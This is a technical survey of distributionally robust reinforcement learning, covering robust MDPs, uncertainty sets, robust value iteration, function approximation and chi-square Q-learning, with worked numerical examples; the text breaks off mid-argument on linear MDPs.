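# Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Policy Gradients

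## Robust Markov decision processes and robust value iteration

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning is used when the environment where the program will run may differ from the one that produced its training data. It looks for the behaviour with the best guaranteed reward across a set of environments similar to the training one.

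The usual motive for robust MDPs is the mismatch between a simulator and the real system. Real trials with a robot are slow and can break things, so engineers train in simulation, but the simulator is always slightly inaccurate. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, mention mass, friction, sensor noise and floor terrain as typical mismatches, and note that standard algorithms often fail under even small ones. Another motive is that transition probabilities estimated from past data contain errors, so the best policy for the estimated model can perform poorly in the real system.

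### The model and the worst-case objective

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, the learner picks an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the next state s′ comes up with probability P(s′|s,a). The function P is the transition kernel. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action in each state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ. The value of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

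V(s; π, P) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The Q-function Q(s,a) is the value, or expected discounted return, of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1−γ).

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single kernel by an uncertainty set U of kernels, usually a ball of radius ρ around the nominal model P₀, the kernel that generated the data. The robust value of a policy is its value under the least favourable member of the set,

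V(s; π) = min over P in U of V(s; π, P),

and the aim is the policy with the highest robust value. It helps to picture a game: the learner commits to a policy, and an adversary who has seen it picks the kernel.

Two works developed the theory. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main theorems about ordinary Markov decision processes extend to the worst case under one condition on U; the journal version is Iyengar (2005). Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently derived the same recursion, and Iyengar credits them with the first sets that are both statistically meaningful and easy to compute with.

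"Robust" has other meanings in this field, and Xu and colleagues use the longer term "distributionally robust" partly to avoid confusion. Here the data are uncorrupted samples from P₀, and only the environment in which the policy will run is uncertain. Other work deals with corrupted data, or with a malicious participant who sends false parameters to a group of cooperating learners. Both problems distort the estimate of P₀, so the uncertainty set is centred in the wrong place.

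### Rectangular sets

The condition is rectangularity. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair:

U = product over all (s,a) of U(s,a), with U(s,a) = { P : D(P, P₀(·|s,a)) ≤ ρ },

where D is some measure of distance between distributions. The adversary's choice at one pair then places no limit on the choice at any other. This is what makes dynamic programming work. Split the adversary's decision into the distribution p for the next step and the kernels P′ for everything after. If every p can go with every P′, then

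min over (p, P′) of E_p[ r + γ · future(P′) ] = min over p of E_p[ r + γ · min over P′ of future(P′) ].

The inner minimum is the robust value of the next state, so the problem over entire kernels splits into small problems, one per state-action pair. Without the product structure, choosing harmful transition probabilities in one state may rule out choosing them in another. The inner minimum then depends on p, and the problem no longer splits this way. Evaluating even a single policy becomes strongly NP-hard in general, a known result restated in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023).

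A weaker version, s-rectangularity, requires only independence between states, so the distributions for different actions within a state may depend on each other. Grand-Clément (2026) illustrates the difference with a small model in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. From a start state, action 1 leads to a good state (reward 1) with probability p and otherwise to a bad state (reward 0). Action 2 has the two probabilities swapped, and both states lead back to the start. The value of p is unknown and can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A policy that always takes action 1 earns nothing when p = 0, as does one that always takes action 2 when p = 1. A policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. The best robust policy under s-rectangularity may therefore have to randomise. If the set were (s,a)-rectangular, the adversary could send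 both actions to the bad state, and every policy would earn zero. Under (s,a)-rectangularity some deterministic policy is always optimal, which is one reason it is preferred in most of the literature.

Iyengar gives an example where the rectangularity condition is plainly wrong. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first says whether it is green, and later names the colour. The same urn determines the probabilities at both stages, but a rectangular set lets the adversary use one composition for the first announcement and another for the second. If the adversary makes all 60 unknown balls green at the first stage and blue at the second, the probability of "not green" is 1/3 and the probability of red given "not green" is also 1/3, so the probability of red is 1/9. The opposite pairing gives a probability of 1. The true probability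 is known to be 1/3, because 30 of the 90 balls are red.

Over an infinite horizon, the same pair (s,a) recurs and the adversary may choose a different transition distribution each time, while a real environment may be unknown but fixed. Iyengar proved that a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, has the same robust value against a fixed adversary as against a changing one. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, show further that policies with memory cannot raise the optimal worst-case value in either case. Iyengar remarks that a learner facing a fixed unknown kernel should adapt as it goes, but by Nilim and El Ghaoui's result, adapting can help only when the true kernel is milder than the worst one.

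*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that only (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular uncertainty sets are compatible with dynamic programming in full generality, although some other sets work in a weaker sense. Linear models usually use d-rectangular sets, in which a few underlying next-state distributions vary independently.

### The robust Bellman operator and value iteration

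For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator T takes a table Q and returns a new one:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · min over P in U(s,a) of E_P[V], where V(s′) = max over a′ of Q(s′,a′).

The ordinary Bellman operator uses the expectation E_P₀[V] where the robust operator takes a minimum. Under s-rectangularity, this minimum can no longer be computed separately for each action, so the update has to find the best mixture of actions against an adversary that chooses the transition distributions for all actions in a state jointly.

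T is a γ-contraction: it brings any two tables closer together by at least the factor γ. The proof is short. Suppose that Q and Q′ differ by at most δ in every entry. Their state values V and V′ then differ by at most δ as well, since taking a maximum cannot enlarge a gap. Let P′ be the distribution in U(s,a) that minimises the expectation of V′. It is also available to the adversary facing V, so

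min over P of E_P[V] ≤ E_P′[V] ≤ E_P′[V′] + δ = min over P of E_P[V′] + δ.

Exchanging V and V′ gives the reverse inequality, so the two minima differ by at most δ. After multiplication by γ, the new entries differ by at most γδ. The argument does not depend on the shape of U(s,a), so it applies to every set described below.

A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application leads to it from any start. The fixed point of T is the Q-function of the best robust policy. Tabular robust value iteration is this repetition:

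1. Set Q(s,a) = 0 for every pair.
2. Compute V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a) for every state.
3. For every pair, find the worst-case expectation of V over U(s,a), multiply it by γ, add r(s,a), and store the result as the new Q(s,a).
4. Go back to step 2 until the table hardly changes, then take the action with the largest Q(s,a) in each state.

Iyengar's version of robust value iteration stops once the change in V falls below (1−γ)ε/(4γ), which guarantees a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible. After k sweeps, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the initial error is at most 10, so 66 sweeps reduce it to below 0.01. Ordinary value iteration has the same guarantee. Policy iteration can also be extended to robust problems, but linear programming cannot, because its constraints are no longer convex.

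### The worst-case expectation for five kinds of set

Only step 3 is new. Implemented directly, it requires minimising over all distributions on the state space, for every pair, in every sweep. For the usual sets, the minimum either has a closed form or can be rewritten by duality as a maximisation over a single number, which requires only the nominal model. Below, P₀ is the nominal distribution at one pair, and min V is the lowest value of any state.

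**Contamination.** The set contains every mixture (1−ρ)P₀ + ρQ, with Q an arbitrary distribution. The adversary controls a fraction ρ of the transitions and sends all of it to the worst state:

(1−ρ) E_P₀[V] + ρ min V.

**Total variation.** The distance is half the sum of absolute differences, ½ Σ |P(s′) − P₀(s′)|, which is the amount of probability that has to move. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the dual form, for non-negative V, as

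max over α between min V and max V of { E_P₀[min(V, α)] − ρ (α − min V) }.

The adversary moves probability to the worst state, taking it from the best states first. States with values above α have lost all their probability.

**Chi-square.** The distance is Σ (P(s′) − P₀(s′))² / P₀(s′), and the dual form is

max over α between min V and max V of { E_P₀[min(V, α)] − √( ρ · Var_P₀[min(V, α)] ) }.

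For small ρ, the worst case is the mean minus √ρ standard deviations. Once ρ is large enough that the adversary would push some probability below zero, that probability is clipped to zero.

**Kullback–Leibler.** The distance is Σ P(s′) log( P(s′)/P₀(s′) ), also called relative entropy. Iyengar's dual form, with λ as the free number, is

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λρ − λ log E_P₀[ exp(−V/λ) ] }.

The adversary multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V(s′)/λ) and rescales, so that likelihood drains smoothly from good states to bad ones.

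**Wasserstein.** This distance requires a notion of how far apart two states are, d(s′,s″). It is the least total cost of turning P₀ into P when moving a unit of probability from s′ to s″ costs d(s′,s″)ᵖ, with p ≥ 1. Putting a price λ on that cost lets each bit of nominal probability choose its own destination, and linear-programming duality gives

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λρ + Σ P₀(s′) · min over s″ of [ V(s″) + λ d(s′,s″)ᵖ ] }.

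To illustrate the differences, suppose an action leads to three possible next states with values 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the nominal mean is 7.4. Every radius is 0.2. The Wasserstein set uses p = 1, with the states on a line in that order, one unit apart. The last column of the table shows an alternative action that leads to the middle state with certainty under the nominal model.

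| Set, radius 0.2 | Worst probabilities for values 10, 6, 0 | Worst-case mean | Worst case of the "certain" 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 7.40 | 6.00 |
| Contamination | 0.40, 0.32, 0.28 | 5.92 | 4.80 |
| Total variation | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 5.40 | 4.80 |
| Chi-square | 0.31, 0.48, 0.21 | 6.01 | 6.00 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.27, 0.43, 0.30 | 5.25 | 6.00 |
| Wasserstein | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 6.20 | 4.80 |

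Under contamination, the adversary reduces all three nominal probabilities by a fifth and moves the removed probability to the worst state. Under total variation, it takes all 0.2 from the best state. The dual form reaches its maximum at α = 10, where the expression is 7.4 − 0.2 × 10 = 5.4. With a radius of 0.6, the adversary would empty the best state and take another 0.1 from the middle one, so α would drop to 6 and the worst case to 1.8. For chi-square, the nominal variance is 9.64, so the worst case is 7.4 − √(0.2 × 9.64), or about 6.01. Here the middle state gains probability because its value is below the mean and the quadratic penalty is large when all the added probability goes to a state with low nominal probability. The Wasserstein adversary takes nothing from the best state, because moving probability from the middle state to the worst lowers the value by 6 per unit of distance,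 while moving it from the best state lowers the value by only 5.

The radii in the table are numerically equal but measure different distances. Iyengar points out that the chi-square distance is never smaller than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the chi-square ball lies inside the Kullback–Leibler ball of equal radius. This is why 6.01 exceeds 5.25.

The last column matters more for the policy. Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler distances are infinite whenever P gives probability to a state that P₀ excludes, so a nominally certain transition remains certain under these sets. With equal rewards, a learner using the Kullback–Leibler set would switch to the safe action (6 against 5.25), whereas a learner using total variation would stay with the risky one (5.4 against 4.8). A Kullback–Leibler ball of any radius gives no protection against an event that the simulator never produces.

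For Kullback–Leibler sets, the radius ρ can be chosen statistically. If the estimate for a state-action pair comes from n observed transitions, then 2n times the divergence of the true distribution from the estimate approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are states. With three states, the 95% radius is about 3/n, so ρ = 0.2 corresponds to roughly 15 observations. No such formula exists when the concern is the gap between simulator and reality, so ρ is then a design choice.

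### The price in time, reward and data

Finding the worst case takes little longer than computing a mean. Iyengar's methods for chi-square and total variation sort the states by value, which takes on the order of |S| log |S| operations for |S| states, compared with |S| for the mean. The Kullback–Leibler dual needs a one-dimensional bisection. Iyengar timed the robust and ordinary algorithms with chi-square sets on random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9. Both needed a little over 150 sweeps, but the robust algorithm took 8 to 9 seconds and the ordinary one just under 5. The gap widened with size, and at 2,000 states the robust algorithm took about 650 seconds and the ordinary one 136, in code that Iyengar had not optimised.

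A robust policy also earns somewhat less reward if the nominal model is correct. Iyengar tested this on random optimal stopping problems with 100 or 200 states and a transition matrix estimated from one long sample path. At the 95% confidence level, the robust policy lost about 15% of the reward under the estimated model, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. The two policies differed in only a few states. Iyengar calls these results, from three simulation runs, preliminary. The worst-case comparison also uses the same uncertainty sets for which the robust policy was optimal, so the robust policy could not have done worse than the ordinary one.

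The effect on data is less obvious. Suppose the learner can draw N next states from P₀ at each pair, estimates P₀ by the observed frequencies, and runs robust value iteration on the estimate. Chen and colleagues compare how many samples this takes for a policy within ε of the best. Up to constants and logarithms, with S states and A actions, the ordinary problem needs SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) samples and the total-variation problem

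SA / ( (1−γ)² · max{1−γ, ρ} · ε² ).

For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, that is 20 times fewer samples. The adversary can send a fifth of the probability to the worst state from any state, so with rewards between 0 and 1, robust values differ by at most 4.8 across states, while ordinary values can differ by nearly 100. The smaller differences are easier to estimate. Chi-square sets require more samples than the ordinary problem, between about 21 and 46 times as many according to the known bounds at the same γ and ρ, because small errors in the estimated P₀ can shift the worst case considerably. Whether robustness requires more data therefore depends on the set.

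All of these methods store one number for every state-action pair and visit every pair in each sweep, which is infeasible when a state is a camera image or a vector of joint angles. A linear approximator replaces the table with a weighted sum of features of the state and action and learns the weights, while a neural approximator uses a neural network and learns its parameters. A policy gradient method adjusts the parameters of the policy itself in small steps in the direction that raises the return.

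## What goes wrong when robust values are approximated

A linear approximator estimates the value of a state s as φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is the state's feature vector and w holds the learned weights. If the feature vectors are the rows of a matrix Φ, the whole value function is Φw. With linear approximation, robust value iteration can go wrong in three ways. Fitting the updated values to the features can destroy the contraction, sampled next states can give biased estimates of the worst case, and the features may be unable to express the updated values.

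### Projection and the loss of contraction

Suppose the learner only wants the robust value of a fixed policy. The robust Bellman operator T turns Φw into new values T(Φw), and usually no choice of weights reproduces these exactly. The standard remedy is a projection Π, which picks the closest function of the form Φw′. Closeness means squared error, with each state weighted by d(s), the share of time that the training data spend there. Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, which they believed to be the first attempt at robust problems too large for a table, look for weights that solve the projected robust Bellman equation

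Φw = ΠT(Φw).

Their method starts from some w, computes the robust target at each sampled state, refits the weights by least squares, and repeats.

This iteration converges if ΠT is a contraction. T is a contraction in the max norm, but Π can increase the max norm of a difference. Π never increases the d-weighted Euclidean norm. In ordinary reinforcement learning, T is also a contraction in that norm if the data come from the policy under evaluation, because d is then the long-run distribution of the chain that T averages over. In the robust problem, d no longer matches that chain because the adversary moves probability to low-value states. If the data rarely visit those states, the projection gives little weight to errors there.

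A small example shows the damage. States A and B have features 1 and 2, so their values are w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the true robust value is zero everywhere and w = 0 represents it perfectly. Under the nominal model the next state is B with probability 0.1, wherever the system is now, and the data therefore spend 10% of the time in B. Take a total-variation set of radius 0.2 and γ = 0.95. If w is negative, B is the worse state, and the adversary raises its probability to 0.3. Both states get the target

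0.95 × (0.7·w + 0.3·2w) = 1.235w,

and the least-squares fit, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, gives w′ = 1.235w × 1.1/1.3 = 1.045w. The error grows by 4.5% in every sweep, without limit. The ordinary update on the same data multiplies w by 0.884 and converges.

Tamar and colleagues exclude such cases by an assumption. Let P̂ be the transition probabilities of the chain that produced the data. There must be a number β below 1 such that, for every P in the uncertainty set and all states s and s′,

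γ P(s′|s, π(s)) ≤ β P̂(s′|s, π(s)).

As in the tabular proof, the targets at s for two value functions y and z differ by at most γ E_P|y − z|, where P is the worst case for one of them. By the assumption, this is at most β E_P̂|y − z|. Neither averaging under P̂ nor applying Π increases the d-weighted norm, so ΠT contracts by the factor β, and the error of its solution is of order 1/(1−β).

Under this assumption, the adversary can make a transition at most β/γ times as likely as it is in the data, and β/γ is less than 1/γ. At γ = 0.95 no transition can become more than about 5% likelier, and at γ = 0.99 the limit is about 1%. Contamination, total-variation and Wasserstein sets can give probability to transitions that never occur in the data, in which case no β satisfies the assumption, however small the radius. Under a chi-square set, a transition with nominal probability 0.1 can rise to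 0.1 + √(0.09ρ), so at γ = 0.95 the radius ρ must stay below about 0.0003. Approaching the limit also makes 1/(1−β) much larger. At γ = 0.95, letting transitions become 4% likelier requires β = 0.988, which raises 1/(1−β) from 20 (its value at β = γ) to 83.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state example, it requires a total-variation radius below 0.0053, although the iteration converges for any radius up to 0.144. But Tamar and colleagues knew of no weaker condition that works for general features, and they show that the iteration may diverge if the inequality fails at just one state, even if that state's value is stored exactly.

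They identify two exceptions. Transitions to a terminal state are exempt because the value there is known to be zero. So in optimal stopping problems, where the only decision is when to quit, the inequality holds for every policy if it holds for the policy that never stops. The other exception is a class of approximators called averagers, whose projection never enlarges the largest entry, so ΠT is a contraction whatever the adversary does.

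They experimented with a stopping problem, pricing American put options, which give the owner the right to sell an asset at a set price up to some date. The asset's price moves up or down by fixed factors, and the uncertainty set is a confidence interval for the probability of an upward move. Averaged over 200 runs, the robust policy earned more than the ordinary one in the lower percentiles of the payoff and less in the upper ones. The difference was larger with less data or a wider interval.

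*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017) makes almost the same assumption, for every action, but its algorithm is given only the shape of the ball around the nominal probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. The algorithm therefore cannot exclude the parts of the ball where probabilities would be negative, and it uses a proxy set that ignores this limit. If m measures how far the proxy extends beyond the true set, the paper's proof of contraction requires β² + γ²m² < 1/2. Summing the assumption's inequality over all next states shows that β is at least γ, so the requirement fails for any discount above 0.71, which corresponds to a horizon of only three or four steps. If the proxy and the true set coincide, β < 1 is enough.

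Roy and colleagues point out that robust learning is always off-policy, because the transition matrices are not fixed even when the policy is, and so the data come from a different chain than the one under evaluation. They therefore also borrow a remedy from off-policy learning, gradient descent on the squared distance between Φw and ΠT(Φw). This method needs no β and extends to smooth nonlinear approximators, but it reaches only a local minimum. Their derivation also assumes that the proxy is exact and that the ball is the same at every pair. In the two-state example, the distance is zero only at w = 0, so descent would find the right answer. In general, the quality of the answer is unclear. Tamar and colleagues had decided against such methods because, without a contraction, little can be said about the solutions they find.

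### The bias of single-sample targets

Tamar and colleagues compute each worst-case expectation from a known uncertainty set, but a model-free learner has only sampled next states. In ordinary Q-learning, one sample s′ is enough because r + γV(s′) is correct on average. One sample is not enough for the robust target, whose dual form is a maximum, over a number α or λ, of an expression that depends on the nominal distribution. A learner that inserts one sample and then maximises picks the best number for each sample separately, while the true worst case is computed with one number for all samples. The average of the separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average, so the estimate is too optimistic.

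In the earlier example with next-state values 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, take the total-variation dual at radius 0.2. For a sampled value v, the best α is v itself, and the estimate is v − 0.2v = 0.8v. Its average is 0.8 × 7.4 = 5.92, while the true worst case is 5.4. The same calculation for the other sets gives:

| Set, radius 0.2 | Average single-sample estimate | True worst case |
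|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| Total variation | 5.92 | 5.40 |
| Chi-square | 7.40 | 6.01 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 7.40 | 5.25 |
| Wasserstein | 6.42 | 6.20 |

A single-sample estimate of the robust value is unbiased for contamination sets, because the worst case is linear in the nominal distribution. With total-variation sets, the learner solves the contamination problem of the same radius. With chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets, the robustness disappears because a single sample has no spread, so the estimate is v whatever the radius. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this point for the Cressie–Read family of divergences, which includes chi-square.

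Larger batches reduce the bias but do not remove it. The total-variation estimate averages 5.61 with two samples and 5.45 with four. Small errors also accumulate, because each target builds on earlier estimates. An excess of 0.05 at every pair raises the learned values by 0.05γ/(1−γ), which is 0.95 at γ = 0.95.

Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias with a random batch size. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, use it for Kullback–Leibler sets as follows:

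1. Draw a random level N, equal to n with probability g(1−g)ⁿ.
2. Draw 2^(N+1) next states from the nominal model at the pair (s,a).
3. Compute the worst case from the whole batch, and subtract the average of the worst cases computed from its two halves.
4. Divide this difference by the probability of the level drawn, and add the estimate from a single sample.

The difference at level n is, on average, the change in the estimate when the batch grows from 2ⁿ to 2^(n+1) samples. Dividing by the level's probability compensates for how rarely it occurs, so the expected result is the single-sample average plus the average differences at all levels. In the total-variation example, this is 5.92 − 0.31 − 0.16 − … = 5.4.

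The choice of g matters a great deal. The expected number of samples is 2g/(2g−1) if g exceeds 1/2, for instance 6 at g = 0.6, and infinite otherwise. An earlier version of the method by Liu and colleagues used g below 1/2, so each update needed infinitely many samples in expectation. If g is too large, high levels are so rare that dividing by their probability makes the variance infinite. Wang, Si and colleagues take g between 1/2 and 3/4, and they obtained the first finite sample bound for a model-free robust method. With S states and A actions it is of order

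SA / ( (1−γ)⁵ ε² p⁶ ρ⁴ ),

where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability. If p is 0.1, that term alone contributes a factor of a million.

*Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Wang, Zou and Wang, 2024) caps the level instead, which keeps the number of samples finite but leaves a bias that shrinks exponentially as the cap rises. Its sample complexity bound is SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²) for total-variation and chi-square sets, with an extra factor of 1/p² for Kullback–Leibler sets. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) adapts a truncated estimator to problems that maximise the average reward per step. Outside robust reinforcement learning, *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (2025) uses random levels to estimate the nonlinear Bellman operator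 for problems whose objective favours some randomness in the policy.

All this requires a simulator that can produce many next states from the same state-action pair on demand, and the robust guarantees above are for tables. A learner following one trajectory may not return to a pair for a long time. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* therefore spreads the estimation over time, updating the dual variable and the averages it depends on with much larger steps than the Q-table. The table hardly changes while the dual variable settles. No single sample changes the dual variable much, so it cannot adapt to each sample as it does in the plug-in estimate. The paper proves convergence in the limit for tables, without a rate.

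Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, get a rate by simplifying the problem. For a small Kullback–Leibler radius, the worst case is approximately the nominal mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. In the three-state example this gives 5.44 instead of 5.25. Their algorithm keeps running estimates of the mean and the mean square of the next state's value for every pair. Both are linear in the nominal distribution, so one sample per update is enough. The slower Q-update only reads the two estimates:

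Q ← Q + (small step) × [ r + γ·mean − γ√(2ρ) · √(mean square − mean²) − Q ].

A tiny constant under the last square root prevents problems where the variance is zero. Wang and Zhang prove that Q converges to the solution of the simplified equation, and that after n updates its error relative to that solution is of order 1/√n and approximately normally distributed. This result, the central limit theorem of the title, in principle allows confidence intervals for learned robust values, but they would still require a practical way to estimate the covariance. The solution of the simplified equation also differs from the true robust Q-function by an amount proportional to ρ.

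The theorem assumes a simulator, a table, a unique best action in every state, and γ(1+√(2ρ)) < 1. At γ = 0.95, the last condition requires a radius ρ below 0.0014. This seems stricter than necessary. The convergence test, on an inventory problem with 16 stock levels, used γ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, which slightly violates the condition because the left-hand side is 1.01. The error still fell at almost exactly the predicted rate, and the theoretical 95% region contained 92.8% of 1,000 runs.

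### Updates that leave the function class

Even when the worst cases are exact and the iteration is stable, the features may be unable to represent the result of an update. In the two-state example with w = −1, the update assigns −1.235 to both states, but the features force B's value to be twice A's. The closest such pair is −1.045 for A and −2.09 for B, which misses the target for B by 0.86. The features can't represent the updates on the way to the correct solution, even though they can represent the solution itself, which is zero in both states.

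Ordinary updates have this problem too, but robustness makes it harder to avoid. Even if every nominal expectation is linear in the features, the chi-square worst case also subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which generally is not. Many analyses assume that the class contains the robust update of each of its members, a property called robust Bellman completeness.

### Chi-square Q-learning from one trajectory

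Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025, revised 2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning …*, address all three problems together. Their learner sees one continuing trajectory under a fixed behaviour policy, with no simulator and no resets. They start from another dual form of the chi-square worst case,

max over η of { η − √(1+ρ) · √( E_P₀[ (η − V)₊² ] ) },

where (x)₊ is x if positive and zero otherwise. One sample estimates the expectation without bias, but not its square root. They remove the root with the identity

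√z = min over u > 0 of { z/(2u) + u/2 },

whose minimum lies at u = √z. The worst case becomes

max over η and u > 0 of { η − ½√(1+ρ) · ( E_P₀[ (η − V)₊² ]/u + u ) }.

The expectation now enters linearly. For fixed η and u, a single transition gives an unbiased estimate of this expression and of its gradient.

In the three-state example with ρ = 0.2, the best choice, η ≈ 14.3 and u ≈ 7.6, gives the correct value of 6.01. A worse choice, such as η = 12 and u = 7, gives 5.76. Because the true value is a maximum over η and u, imperfect choices always underestimate it, whereas the plug-in bias is toward overestimation. The learner avoids the plug-in bias because it fixes η and u for each state-action pair before it sees the next state.

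Both numbers depend on the state-action pair, so Mandal and colleagues represent them by linear functions of features, with their own learned parameters. The objective is jointly concave in these parameters, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. The gradients contain 1/u², which grows without bound as u approaches zero, so the method keeps u at or above a floor ℓ > 0. This floor changes the worst case by at most √(1+ρ)·ℓ/2.

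The algorithm works in blocks and keeps the value function in the targets frozen within each block:

1. Copy the current Q-function and hold it fixed.
2. Use n₁ transitions to learn η and u for this frozen function.
3. Use another n₂ transitions to fit new Q-weights to the resulting robust targets.
4. Limit the fitted values to the range ±1/(1−γ), which contains all possible returns for rewards between −1 and 1, and start the next block.

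Within a block the learner solves a regression problem with a fixed target, which cannot feed back on itself. Across blocks, the proof uses the contraction of the exact operator T and treats the projection as a source of error. No condition such as Tamar's β is needed. After b blocks, the expected largest error of Q is at most

γᵇ × (initial error) + 1/(1−γ) × { e₂ + (γ/μ)·[ e₁ + e_dual + √(1+ρ)·ℓ/2 ] + e_class }.

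Here e₁ and e₂ are the statistical errors of steps 2 and 3, which approach zero as the amount of data grows. The term e_dual is the error from representing η and u by features, and μ measures how well the data cover all directions in feature space. The last term, e_class, is the largest error that projecting and then applying the limit in step 4 can introduce into the robust update of any function in the class. Mandal and colleagues note that e_class can be nonzero even if the features can represent the optimal robust Q-function.

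The bound holds for every γ below 1, but its usefulness depends on e_class. In the two-state example, a chi-square radius of about 0.44 produces the same worst case as before. Even with unlimited data and exact η and u, the frozen-target algorithm multiplies any negative starting weight w by 1.045 per block until the value limit of −20 takes effect. It settles at values of about −11 for A and −20 for B, although the true values are zero. These errors are consistent with the theorem because e_class is above 8 here and the bound multiplies it by 1/(1−γ) = 20. Freezing the target and limiting the values prevent unbounded divergence, but large errors can remain when the features are unsuitable.

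If the features are good enough for accuracy ε, a trajectory of length on the order of ε⁻⁶ is enough, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore multiplies the data in the bound by 64, compared with 4 for the tabular simulator methods. The increase comes from step 2, where the floor ℓ must shrink with ε and the gradients grow like 1/ℓ². The greedy policy can also fall short of the optimal value by up to 2/(1−γ) times the error in Q, which is 40 times the error at γ = 0.95.

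Mandal and colleagues first tested the method on a small gridworld with a cliff, storing the Q-function in a table so e_class was zero. Over 6 million transitions, the Q-function approached the exact robust solution, and the learned policy kept away from the cliff. Floors of 0.1 and 0.3 gave smaller final errors than a floor of 1. The ordinary learner did better than the robust one when moves went astray about as often as in training.

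In their neural experiment, a controller must swing a pendulum upright using three possible torques. In training, each nonzero torque reverses direction with probability 0.10. The chi-square radius of 0.25 covers reversal probabilities up to 0.25. All versions start from the same network, trained for 150,000 steps with Double DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method. Each then trains for 30 more blocks with either ordinary or robust targets. One robust version computes η and u linearly from the frozen network's last hidden layer, and the other computes them with separate neural networks.

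At a reversal probability of 0.25, the linear version scored 129 points more per 200-step episode than its ordinary counterpart, with a 95% interval from 95 to 164 over ten training runs. The fully neural version gained 125 points, with an interval from 86 to 165. The differences were small at reversal probabilities of 0 and 0.05, so robust training lowered scores little, if at all, under milder conditions in this task. The comparison with ordinary Double DQN includes no other robust method, so it does not test whether the new target is better than simpler ones. The theorem does not cover these networks, because their features change during training and the objective for η and u is no longer concave when neural networks represent them.

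## Linear approximation with factored uncertainty sets

The features in the two-state example could not represent the robust update because they were unrelated to the transition probabilities. In a linear MDP, the features of a state-action pair determine its next-state distribution. If the uncertainty set has the same structure, every robust update is exactly linear in the features.

### Linear MDPs and d-rectangular sets

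A linear MDP has a known feature vector φ(s,a) with d entries and d next-state distributions μ₁, …, μ_d, called factors, which the learner does not know. Rewards and nominal transitions are weighted sums:

r(s,a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) θᵢ and P₀(s′|s,a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) μᵢ(s′).

The features are non-negative and sum to 1, so a transition can be sampled by first drawing factor i with probability φᵢ(s,a) and then drawing the next state from μᵢ. The state and action affect only the first draw. With ten factors, there are ten distributions to learn about, regardless of the number of states.

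The usual definition, as in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), is looser because it lets the μᵢ be signed measures, which can assign negative weight to some states. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, need probability distributions because they put a ball around each one. The two-state example satisfies neither definition. Both states lead to B with probability 0.1, but the single feature is 1 in A and 2 in B, so μ(B) would have to equal both 0.1 and 0.05.

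A d-rectangular set lets the adversary replace each factor μᵢ separately with any distribution μ′ᵢ within distance ρ of it. The features don't change, so the new kernel is Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) μ′ᵢ. Ma and colleagues introduced these sets for linear models in 2022. If every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere, then d is the number of pairs and the set is the (s,a)-rectangular set from the tabular theory.

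### Why the robust Q-function is linear

Take any value function V, linear or not, and apply the robust Bellman operator at a pair (s,a).

1. Under a kernel from the set, the expected next value is Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) E_μ′ᵢ[V].
2. Each term contains only its own μ′ᵢ, and its weight φᵢ(s,a) is not negative. The adversary therefore minimises the sum by minimising every expectation separately.
3. Let mᵢ be the lowest value of E_μ′ᵢ[V] over the ball around μᵢ. This number depends on V and on the factor, but not on s or a.
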